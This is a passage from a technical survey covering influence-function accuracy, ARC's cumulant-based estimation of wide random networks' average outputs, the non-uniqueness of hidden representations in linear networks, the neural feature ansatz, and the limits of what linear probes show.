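| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9 image classifier | Random 1% | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | Random 1% | 0.97 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2, continued training | One example in one update | 0.73 to 0.84 |
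| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | One example in one update | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues | 86-million-weight language model, whole run | Random subsets | 0.17 and 0.22 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152-million-weight language model, 100-step stretches | Random subsets | 0.86 to 0.99 |

Some earlier failures came from crude approximations of $H^{-1}$. For a ResNet-9, Wang and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.6 by computing this inverse more accurately and averaging over several models. Earlier methods of this kind also assumed plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight using past gradients. On GPT-2, assuming plain gradient descent lowered the correlation to between 0.37 and 0.48. Deng and colleagues also found higher correlations at lower learning rates, where a first-order approximation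 tends to be more accurate.

Ilyas and Engstrom's near-perfect scores show that a first-order estimate can work in a deep network if it follows the actual training run. Older methods scored only 0.25 on the same image task and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. The new method's accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%. For each test example, it also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it works only if small changes in the data's importance change the result smoothly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition without modification.

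Long training runs can also make the calculation overflow. When Lee and colleagues differentiated backward through 30,518 steps, the running gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, and a standard 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about $10^{38}$. About 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Limiting the gradient's size fixed the overflow but produced the low correlations in the table. Each correlation comes from only 12 retrained models, too few to distinguish it from zero or to rule out a moderate correlation.

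The accurate scores for short stretches also applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new rankings of the same blocks of text correlated with the old ones at between $-0.01$ and $0.09$. Patterns across types of data were more stable. In every setting, worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked arithmetic examples from a later phase of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random.

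People often use influence scores to find where a model learned something, and Sindlinger and colleagues tested this. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and selected test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. For each case, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern or fact. In their largest models, the best method's top ten contained the pattern 86% of the time for sentences like "There are few cars", but about 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. A keyword search found the reflexives every time. A low share doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Testing that would require removing the high-scoring sentences and retraining.

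## Can a wide network's average output be computed from its weights?

People normally estimate a network's average output over random inputs by running the network on a sample of them. It might be possible to compute this average from the weights without running the network, much as influence functions try to replace thousands of retraining runs with one calculation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to do this.

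### Sampling as the standard to beat

Averaging a network's output over $N$ independent random inputs estimates its mean output with a mean squared error equal to the output's variance divided by $N$, whatever the network does inside. Sampling requires no understanding of the network, so if a method that analyses the weights is less accurate with the same amount of computation, it probably fails to capture something about how the network works.

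Understanding a network's structure should help most with estimating the probability of rare events. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate the three probabilities with about three million runs in total and then multiply them. Estimating the probability of catastrophe by sampling it directly would take about $10^{18}$ runs.

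ARC conjectures that some such analysis can always do at least as well as sampling. Its matching sampling principle concerns a network $M_\theta(c,x)$ with weights $\theta$, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. For every architecture there exists an estimator $G$, and for all weights $\theta$ there exists an explanation $\pi$ at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$,

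$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The estimator may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and the right-hand side is the error of sampling with that many runs. Without the random context, $\pi$ could be the answer itself.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a mechanistic estimator as one that never assumes unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has $2^b$ possible inputs, a crude analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator gives $100/2^b$ unless $\pi$ explains why the other inputs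 should behave the same way.

ARC had hoped to replace this informal requirement with a stronger, formal conjecture. Sampling's squared errors after 1, 2, 3 and more runs are proportional to $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$, so their sum is infinite. The conjecture was that there is always some mechanistic estimator for which this sum is finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) gives a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model and checked in the proof language Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts queries to a random function, which makes the version about computation very likely false too. The matching sampling principle is still open.

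### One neuron

ARC has worked on the principle for one class of random problems at a time. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) treats problems such as counting the solutions of a random logical formula. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the main result for neural networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary fully connected network.

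Start with one ReLU neuron whose inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Its incoming signal $z=w^\top x$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma=\|w\|$, so its average output is

$$\mathbb E\max(0,z)=\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

For $w=(3,4)$, $\sigma=5$ and the average is about 1.99. Sampling would take more than 20,000 runs to bring the typical error down to 1% of this average. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of such neurons, so applying the formula to each one gives the network's exact average.

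A second hidden layer makes the average harder to compute, because its neurons receive sums of first-layer outputs, and these sums are correlated with each other and no longer Gaussian.

### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues describe the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the covariances. The third-order cumulant of three activations is the average product of their deviations from their means. A Gaussian distribution has zero cumulants at order three and above, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far the activations are from Gaussian.

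The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order $r$:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean zero, the identity matrix as covariance and no higher cumulants.
2. Multiply by the weights. The means $\mu$ become $W\mu$, the covariances $\Sigma$ become $W\Sigma W^\top$, and each third-order cumulant becomes a sum with three factors of $W$. This step is exact.
3. Apply the activation function, which requires an approximation.
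4. Repeat for each layer and return the means at the output.

For step 3, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian distribution. For ReLU and a standard Gaussian $z$,

$$\max(0,z)=\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}}+\frac z2+\frac{z^2-1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}+\cdots .$$

The first term is the average from the one-neuron case. If two neurons receive standard Gaussian signals with correlation $\rho$, multiplying their expansions and averaging gives the covariance of their outputs:

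$$\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\cdots .$$

At $\rho=0.1$, these two terms give 0.0258, with an error below 0.01%. In a wide random network, the correlation between two different neurons is typically of order $1/\sqrt m$, so the algorithm can drop the later terms. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, where the two terms give 0.330 instead of 0.341, and this 3% error doesn't shrink as the network widens. The algorithm therefore separately handles cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, by also expanding powers of the activation function. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and one other, the final error no longer fell as the network widened.

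Higher cumulants add further terms to these sums. With these terms included, the mean squared error falls as $1/m^r$, but the method must track $m^r$ cumulants of order $r$. For $r \ge 3$, a factorised version stores the cumulants as products of smaller tables, which reduces the running time by a factor of about $m$ without changing the answer.

### The two theorems

Both theorems fix the number of hidden layers $L$ and assume polynomial activation functions. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $2/m$, and the inputs are standard Gaussians. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ may depend on the width but must not shrink faster than every power of $1/m$.

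The first theorem is that, as $m\to\infty$, the basic algorithm estimates each output's average with a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ in time $O(m^2/\varepsilon^2)$. Sampling has the same error and running time, up to constants. The second theorem adds the condition $\varepsilon^2=O(1/m^2)$, under which the factorised algorithm takes only $O(m/\varepsilon^2)$ time, a factor of $m$ faster than sampling.

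For $m=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon^2=10^{-6}$, sampling needs a million runs, each with about a million multiplications per layer, for a total of $10^{12}$ per layer. Tracking means and covariances requires about $2\times10^9$ multiplications per layer, mainly for the two matrix products in $W\Sigma W^\top$. This comparison ignores the constants in the error, which the theorems don't specify and which depend on depth.

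The algorithm takes the weights of one network, but the guarantee only covers its average error over random draws of those weights. The error may be much larger for some draws, although at most 1% of draws can have a squared error above 100 times the average. Wu and colleagues believe the proofs extend to ReLU and other common activation functions with more work.

### Experiments at width 256

The experiments in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2026) already use ReLU. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a factor of 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points more evenly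 than chance would, gained only a factor of 1 to 10 over ordinary sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise the code.

To test rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. With about the same computation as the algorithm, sampling could run the network 5,695 times, and it does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities around two in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

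### Deeper networks

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the output's variance, is at most $(L/m)^r$ times a constant that depends on $r$. For $r=3$ and a width of 256, $(L/m)^r$ is about 1 in 262,000 with four layers but 1 in 512 with 32 layers. In the experiments, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling at eight layers when $r$ reached 4.

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center invited others to improve on these results. Contestants receive random ReLU networks and must estimate their average outputs within a fixed computing budget, by any method. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of width 256. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial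 survey by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), describes one entry that cut the third-order algorithm's error by 77% but still had about eight times the error of a method that runs the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs.

The matching sampling principle is only that a good enough estimator exists, so this doesn't refute it. But nobody seems to have found such an estimator for networks this deep. For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make cumulant methods more competitive. That returns $L/m$ to $1/64$, its value in the four-layer experiments. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and no final ranking seems to be public yet.

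### Why the weights must be random

Random weights make this calculation possible, whereas other researchers use random networks mainly as controls, for example when testing probes. A neuron in a wide random network adds up many weakly related signals, so its input is close to Gaussian, and the low-order cumulants describe most of the remaining difference. Training can produce weights for which this approximation fails.

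Suppose three activations are each $+1$ or $-1$, the first two are independent fair coin flips, and the third is their product. All three means and all three covariances are zero, just as they would be if the three activations were independent. A neuron that fires only when all three are $+1$ would fire one time in eight if they were independent, but it actually fires one time in four. The dependence first appears in the third-order cumulant. With ten such activations whose product is always $+1$, any nine are independent, and the dependence first appears at order ten. At width 256 there are about $10^{24}$ cumulants of that order, so an algorithm can't track them all and would need a way to identify the ones that matter.

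ARC proposes to supply this information as "advice", which is extra data specifying the higher-order cumulants the estimator should track. Because every network starts out random, the advice could begin empty and change a little with each training step. It might be a more structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts that this works quite as stated. For example, a network might first apply a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights. The useful structure could then be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

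Winer says the eventual aim is to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour in this way and train the network to reduce it. That would also require a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which no simple formula describes. So far ARC has reported only partial progress on trained networks, specifically those with a very wide hidden layer of random weights and a trained output layer.

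### AlgZoo

Even very small trained networks are difficult to analyze. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC considers an explanation of one of these networks good if it gives a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy that is competitive with sampling.

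The network for lists of two numbers has 10 weights. Its decision depends on the sign of $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where the coefficients vary between regions of the plane. In the regions where an error is possible, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only in a thin wedge beside the line $x_0=x_1$, which covers about $1/(2\pi\times2048)$ of the plane, or 1 in 13,000. This fraction is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision.

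A network with 32 weights handles lists of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers roughly matched sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries in its weights. The next network they studied closely has 432 weights and handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do, which is mostly to track the largest number so far, sometimes leaving out one entry. This didn't lead to an estimate competitive with sampling, because most of the other neurons have dense connections and the approximation errors build up. Sampling is hard to match even here, since 10,000 random lists give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has posed this network as an open challenge.

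### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

ARC's plan assumes that unlikely behaviour has a reason that a short explanation can capture. The computational no-coincidence conjecture makes one version of this assumption precise. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) state the conjecture for random reversible circuits, which scramble strings of $3b$ bits without losing information. The unlikely behaviour here is that no input ending in $b$ zeros produces an output ending in $b$ zeros.

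There are $2^{2b}$ such inputs. If the outputs were independent random strings, each would end in $b$ zeros with probability $2^{-b}$, so the chance that none does is about $e^{-2^b}$, or $10^{-445}$ for $b=10$. The conjecture says that some polynomial-time verifier can check a circuit against a proposed explanation. For every circuit with the property, it accepts some explanation. For at least 99% of random circuits, it accepts none. The verifier can therefore wrongly accept up to 1% of circuits, far more than have the property. Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, including inside AI models.

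To move the question to neural networks, they needed random networks that behave like random functions. They consider a finite set of fixed inputs of equal length, none a multiple of another, and Gaussian weights scaled to keep the variance of each neuron's incoming signal at 1. For every nonlinear activation function $\phi$ with a finite mean square, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as depth and width grow if and only if

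$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}[\phi(z)]=0 .$$

The proof also uses Hermite expansions. If the signals for two inputs are uncorrelated at one layer, their correlation at the next is $(\mathbb E\,\phi)^2/\mathbb E[\phi^2]$, which is zero only if the activation $\phi$ has mean zero. ReLU has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so correlations that start at 0 rise to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over three layers and approach 1 with depth. With $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ subtracted from the ReLU's output, a correlation of 0.5 instead falls to 0.43 and 0.36 over two layers and continues towards zero.

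The theorem averages over random weights with the inputs fixed, whereas Wu and colleagues fix the weights and average over inputs. It also relies on an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson propose a no-coincidence conjecture for these zero-mean networks, in which the surprising property is that no input in a given set makes every output negative. Their theorem gives a reason to test the idea on such networks, but doesn't prove that the explanations exist.

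## Does the hidden layer of a linear network reveal what it computes?

On its own, the function that a two-layer linear network computes puts almost no limits on the hidden layer, but some kinds of training lead to hidden layers that do reflect the function. Much research on hidden layers assumes that the way a network represents its inputs reflects what it computes. For example, researchers often conclude that two networks work in similar ways if the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both. Two-layer linear networks are simple enough to check this assumption exactly.

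### One function, many hidden layers

A two-layer linear network computes $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, and its hidden activations are $h=W_1x$. Multiply the first layer by any invertible matrix $Q$ and the second by its inverse:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,x=W_2W_1x .$$

Every hidden activation vector changes from $h$ to $Qh$, but the output stays the same for every input.

For example, the function $3x_1+4x_2$ has a simple implementation with two hidden neurons that copy the inputs and a second layer with weights $(3,4)$. Choosing $Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ turns this network into

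$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=(3,\;4-3t).$$

The input $(1,0)$ now has hidden activations $(1,0)$, and the input $(0,1)$ has hidden activations $(t,1)$. The outputs are 3 and 4 for every $t$. But the cosine similarity between the two activation vectors is $t/\sqrt{t^2+1}$, which is 0 for $t=0$, 0.71 for $t=1$ and $-0.71$ for $t=-1$. Conversely, changing only the second layer gives a different function with the same hidden activations.

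### Four kinds of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights that minimises the squared training error of a two-layer linear network. Their result holds for any training data if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. They sort these solutions into four classes by what else the weights minimise. In the table, the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

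| Class | What else it minimises | Similarities between hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Determined by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Determined by the training data |

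The researchers illustrated the freedom in the first two classes by arranging a network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task. In the last two classes, the data determine the activations up to a rotation or reflection. This fixes every similarity between activations but leaves each neuron's role arbitrary.

Suppose the training inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with targets 3 and 4. The last two classes then coincide. The product $W_2W_1=(3,4)$ has length 5, so $\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|$ is at least 5 and the sum of their squares is at least 10. The only networks that reach 10 are

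$$W_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\,r\,(3,4),\qquad W_2=\sqrt5\,r^\top,$$

where $r$ is any column vector of length 1. Both inputs now have hidden activations along $r$, so their cosine similarity is 1. The hidden layer keeps only the one number that the task requires.

### Why robustness to noise can fix the representation

Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data determine its similarities. They asked what advantage such a representation might have. It doesn't lower error on new data or make the network more robust to noise in the inputs, because both depend only on the function the network computes.

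Noise in the weights is different. If the weights change by small random amounts $\Xi_1$ and $\Xi_2$, the output changes by

$$W_2\Xi_1x+\Xi_2W_1x+\Xi_2\Xi_1x .$$

The first term grows with the second layer's weights, and the second grows with the hidden activations. When the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected error is a constant plus a multiple of $\|W_1X\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$, so only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise it. In the example, if the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in the second layer and $\sigma^2/2$ in the first, the total squared error over both inputs rises by $27\sigma^2+2\sigma^4$ for the network that copies its inputs and by $10\sigma^2+2\sigma^4$ for the minimum-norm network.

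So a network that is as robust as possible to weight noise must have a task-specific representation. This doesn't prove that training produces such a network, because the analysis makes no assumption about how the network learns.

### The same freedom in ReLU networks

An arbitrary $Q$ would change the function of a ReLU network, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The function does not change, however, if one multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, splits a neuron into two copies with half the outgoing weight each, or adds neurons with no outgoing weight.

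Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, starting from small weights. The similarities between its hidden representations reflected the digit classes. The researchers then changed the network so that these similarities no longer reflected the classes, while preserving its function exactly. They also reshaped the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. This is a weaker demonstration because the network's outputs could still change.

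The effects of noise resembled those in the linear theory. Rescaling, duplicating or adding neurons made the test error rise faster under weight noise. Duplicating neurons did less harm than the other two changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

These results are a problem for studies that compare networks by their activations, and they are also relevant to conclusions drawn from probes. In simulations with linear networks, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which classes of solution the two networks belonged to, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

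### The neural feature ansatz

In a linear network, the dot product between the hidden activations of $x$ and $x'$ is $x^\top W_1^\top W_1x'$. The Gram matrix $W_1^\top W_1$ therefore determines all the hidden similarities. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training ties this matrix to the network's function. They compared it with the average gradient outer product,

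$$A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

For a direction $z$ of length 1, $z^\top Az$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes along $z$. The corresponding number for the Gram matrix, $z^\top W_1^\top W_1z$, is the squared length of the first layer's response to $z$. The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) is the conjecture that in a trained network

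$$W_1^\top W_1\;\propto\;A^\alpha$$

for some $\alpha>0$. Taking a power of $A$ raises its eigenvalues to that power and leaves its eigenvectors unchanged. The original version had $\alpha=1$. If the conjecture is true, the first layer responds most strongly to the input directions that most affect the output.

The ansatz holds exactly for a linear network whose layers are balanced, meaning that $W_1W_1^\top=W_2^\top W_2$. Suppose such a network computes $3x_1+4x_2$. The gradient is $(3,4)$ everywhere, so

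$$A=\begin{pmatrix}9&12\\12&16\end{pmatrix}=W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2W_1=W_1^\top(W_1W_1^\top)W_1=(W_1^\top W_1)^2 .$$

The first layer's Gram matrix is therefore the square root of $A$. The only non-zero eigenvalue of $A$ is 25, so taking the square root amounts to dividing by 5:

$$W_1^\top W_1=A^{1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}1.8&2.4\\2.4&3.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network that copies its inputs computes the same function, but its Gram matrix is the identity, which isn't proportional to any power of $A$.

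Balanced layers stay balanced under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_2W_1$. The layers then change at rates $-W_2^\top G$ and $-GW_1^\top$, and both $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ change at the rate

$$-W_2^\top GW_1^\top-W_1G^\top W_2 .$$

Their difference never changes.

### Deeper networks and weight decay

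The same argument works for $L$ linear layers if every adjacent pair is balanced at the start. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, state the result as

$$W_1^\top W_1=A^{1/L}$$

at every moment of training. The exponent was not new, since Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, had proved a version for every layer, with exponent $1/L$ for the first.

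The exponent matters when there are several outputs. If a network computes $4x_1$ and $x_2$, the eigenvalues of $A$ are 16 and 1. The first layer's Gram matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 1 if the network has two layers, and 2 and 1 if it has four. With a single output, $A$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so all its powers are proportional and the exponent affects only the overall scale.

Ordinary random weights aren't balanced, and gradient flow alone preserves the imbalance. Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2024 that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks the imbalance as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Tansley and colleagues use this to prove that the ansatz holds in the limit from any starting weights. The imbalance can take a long time to shrink, however. In gradient descent, $t$ is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate, so with $\lambda=0.01$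 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, reducing the imbalance to 1% of its initial size takes about 2.3 million steps.

In one of their experiments, with five linear layers followed by a ReLU layer, the cosine similarity between $W_1^\top W_1$ and $A^{1/5}$ (computed for the linear part) rose from 0.915 to 1.000. Because the similarity started so high, a value around 0.9 is not strong evidence that a network has learned anything.

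### How both results can be true

Linear networks with many different hidden layers can compute the same function. This freedom is compatible with the ansatz, which covers only the networks that gradient flow reaches from balanced weights or with weight decay. The matrix $A$ depends only on the function and the inputs. Two balanced linear networks of the same depth that compute the same function therefore have the same Gram matrix, and so the same similarities in the first hidden layer.

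Multiplying the hidden layer by $Q$ generally destroys the balance. For example, the network that copies its inputs has $W_1W_1^\top=I$, while $W_2^\top W_2$ has entries 9, 12, 12 and 16. Its training error is zero, so plain gradient descent would not change it. Weight decay would move it towards a solution with smaller weights. In two-layer networks, the balanced solutions that compute the least-squares function are exactly the minimum weight-norm class of Braun and colleagues.

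Even one step of training from random weights can move a network towards a task-specific representation. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, analyse infinitely wide linear networks in the mean-field regime. With $p$ inputs, the hidden similarities in every layer start out equal to the input similarities $K=X^\top X/p$. After one step of size $\eta$, those in hidden layer $\ell$ become

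$$K+\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\,\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}\;K\,y\,y^\top K,$$

where $y$ is the vector of targets. For the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with targets 3 and 4, the cosine similarity starts at 0. With $\eta=1$, one step raises it to 0.59 in the first hidden layer and 0.98 in the fourth, close to the value of 1 in a balanced network. In the kernel regime it would stay near 0, because the hidden activations barely change.

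### Where the ansatz fails in nonlinear networks

Tansley and colleagues give a simple counterexample, $f(x)=\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$, with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. A ReLU network with two hidden neurons and no biases can compute this only if each neuron reads one input, so its Gram matrix is diagonal. But both inputs are positive a quarter of the time, which gives

$$A=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

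No positive power of this matrix is diagonal, so the ansatz fails for every $\alpha$. Adding a third neuron with incoming weights $(1,1)$ and no outgoing weight makes the Gram matrix proportional to $A$. Whether the ansatz holds can therefore depend on a neuron that has no effect on the output. Without the third neuron, the failure is mild by the usual measure, since the cosine similarity between the identity matrix and $A$ is 0.89.

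Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues show in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) that the failure can be much larger. They consider two-layer networks with squared activations, at least seven hidden neurons and the target $\tau x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, where $\tau$ is small. Almost every training input is $(1,1,0,0)$, where the output depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$, so these dominate $A$. But the network must also fit the rare other inputs, and under weight decay it puts most of its weight on $x_3$ and $x_4$, whose product has the larger coefficient. They prove that, for every power $\alpha$ and every tolerance, some version of this task brings the cosine similarity below the tolerance in every network that minimises the penalised loss. In a trained network with ten hidden neurons, the similarity was below 0.068.

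### Measured correlations

These counterexamples use specially chosen tasks. In the 2022 experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets and found median correlations above 0.85 between the Gram matrix and $A$. On four face-recognition tasks, such as detecting a smile, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97. The method made high correlations more likely, because on the tabular datasets the first layer started near zero and the researchers subtracted the starting weights before computing the Gram matrix.

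They also tested whether the matrices identified what a network relied on. For a network trained to detect lipstick, both matrices highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance.

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) explain in *Feature learning as alignment* why gradient descent tends to produce this agreement. Each update changes the first layer most along the hidden directions to which the output is most sensitive. In one trained network, the correlation was 0.93, but it fell to 0.53 when they randomised those directions while keeping the same range of sensitivities. With large starting weights, the agreement didn't develop.

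Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, studies a weaker condition, that the Gram matrix and $A$ share eigenvectors, and concludes that training doesn't always produce it. In several trained networks, the related mismatch inside a layer was small mainly because larger mismatches cancelled each other out.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues instead derive an identity that holds exactly wherever training with weight decay comes to rest. For a layer with weights $W$, inputs $h_i$ and loss $\ell_i$ on example $i$, setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero and multiplying by $W^\top$ gives

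$$W^\top W=-\frac1{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^\top .$$

In the first layer, $h_i$ is the input $x_i$, and the gradient of the loss depends on the network only through its function. So if two fully connected networks compute the same function after converging on the same data with the same $\lambda$, their first layers must have the same Gram matrix, even if the networks are nonlinear. This determines the similarities before the ReLU, but not necessarily those after it.

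The identity holds only when training has very nearly converged, because dividing by $\lambda$ magnifies any remaining gradient. In ReLU networks trained on small photographs with $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the two sides of the identity correlated poorly for most of training and almost perfectly at the end.

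## What does a successful probe prove?

Suppose a linear probe reads a language model's activations and correctly predicts, for 95% of new sentences, whether they contain a negation. People may take this result as evidence that a linear readout can find the property in the activations, that training put it there, or that the model uses it to produce its output. The probe's accuracy establishes only the first claim, and only for sentences like those tested. A probe can read properties even from random layers, which were never trained to contain them. Showing that a model uses a property is harder still, and the usual tests, which remove the property or swap its value, can also fail.

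### What random layers already provide

In the kernel regime, a probe mostly reads what the random starting weights provided. Each neuron moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$ during training, so the layer's whole activation vector $h(x)$, which has length of order $\sqrt m$, moves by a distance of order 1. A probe fitted by least squares with a fixed penalty on its weights depends on the activations only through the products

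$$\frac{h(x)^\top h(x')}{m},$$

which change by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$, or roughly 1% for $m=10{,}000$. For a fixed set of labelled examples, the probe's predictions before and after training become identical as the width grows. The network has still learned to fit its data, but the probe would have been just as accurate before training.

A linear probe can read complex properties from a random layer. The earlier theorem about reading the AND of every pair of features guarantees only that suitable weights exist. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) also proves a version for one ReLU layer with independent Gaussian weights and no biases. With overwhelming probability over the weights, every AND is linearly readable with error below $\varepsilon$. For fixed $k$, the required width is about $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic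 factors in $d$.

The readout for one pair is simple. It gives a neuron a weight of $+1$ if the neuron's two incoming weights from that pair have the same sign, and $-1$ if they have opposite signs. If either feature is off, its incoming weight has no effect on the neuron, and the sign of that weight is a fair coin flip. The positive and negative terms then cancel on average. If both features are on, same-sign weights reinforce each other. With standard Gaussian weights and no other feature on, neurons with same-sign weights have an average output of 0.798, compared with 0.330 for the others. The readout therefore averages

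$$\tfrac12(0.798)-\tfrac12(0.330)\approx0.234,$$

and dividing by 0.234 gives 1 for "both on" and 0 otherwise. When exactly two features are on, 1,800 random neurons bring the typical error down to about 0.1. If there are 1,000 features, this applies to each of the roughly 500,000 pairs.

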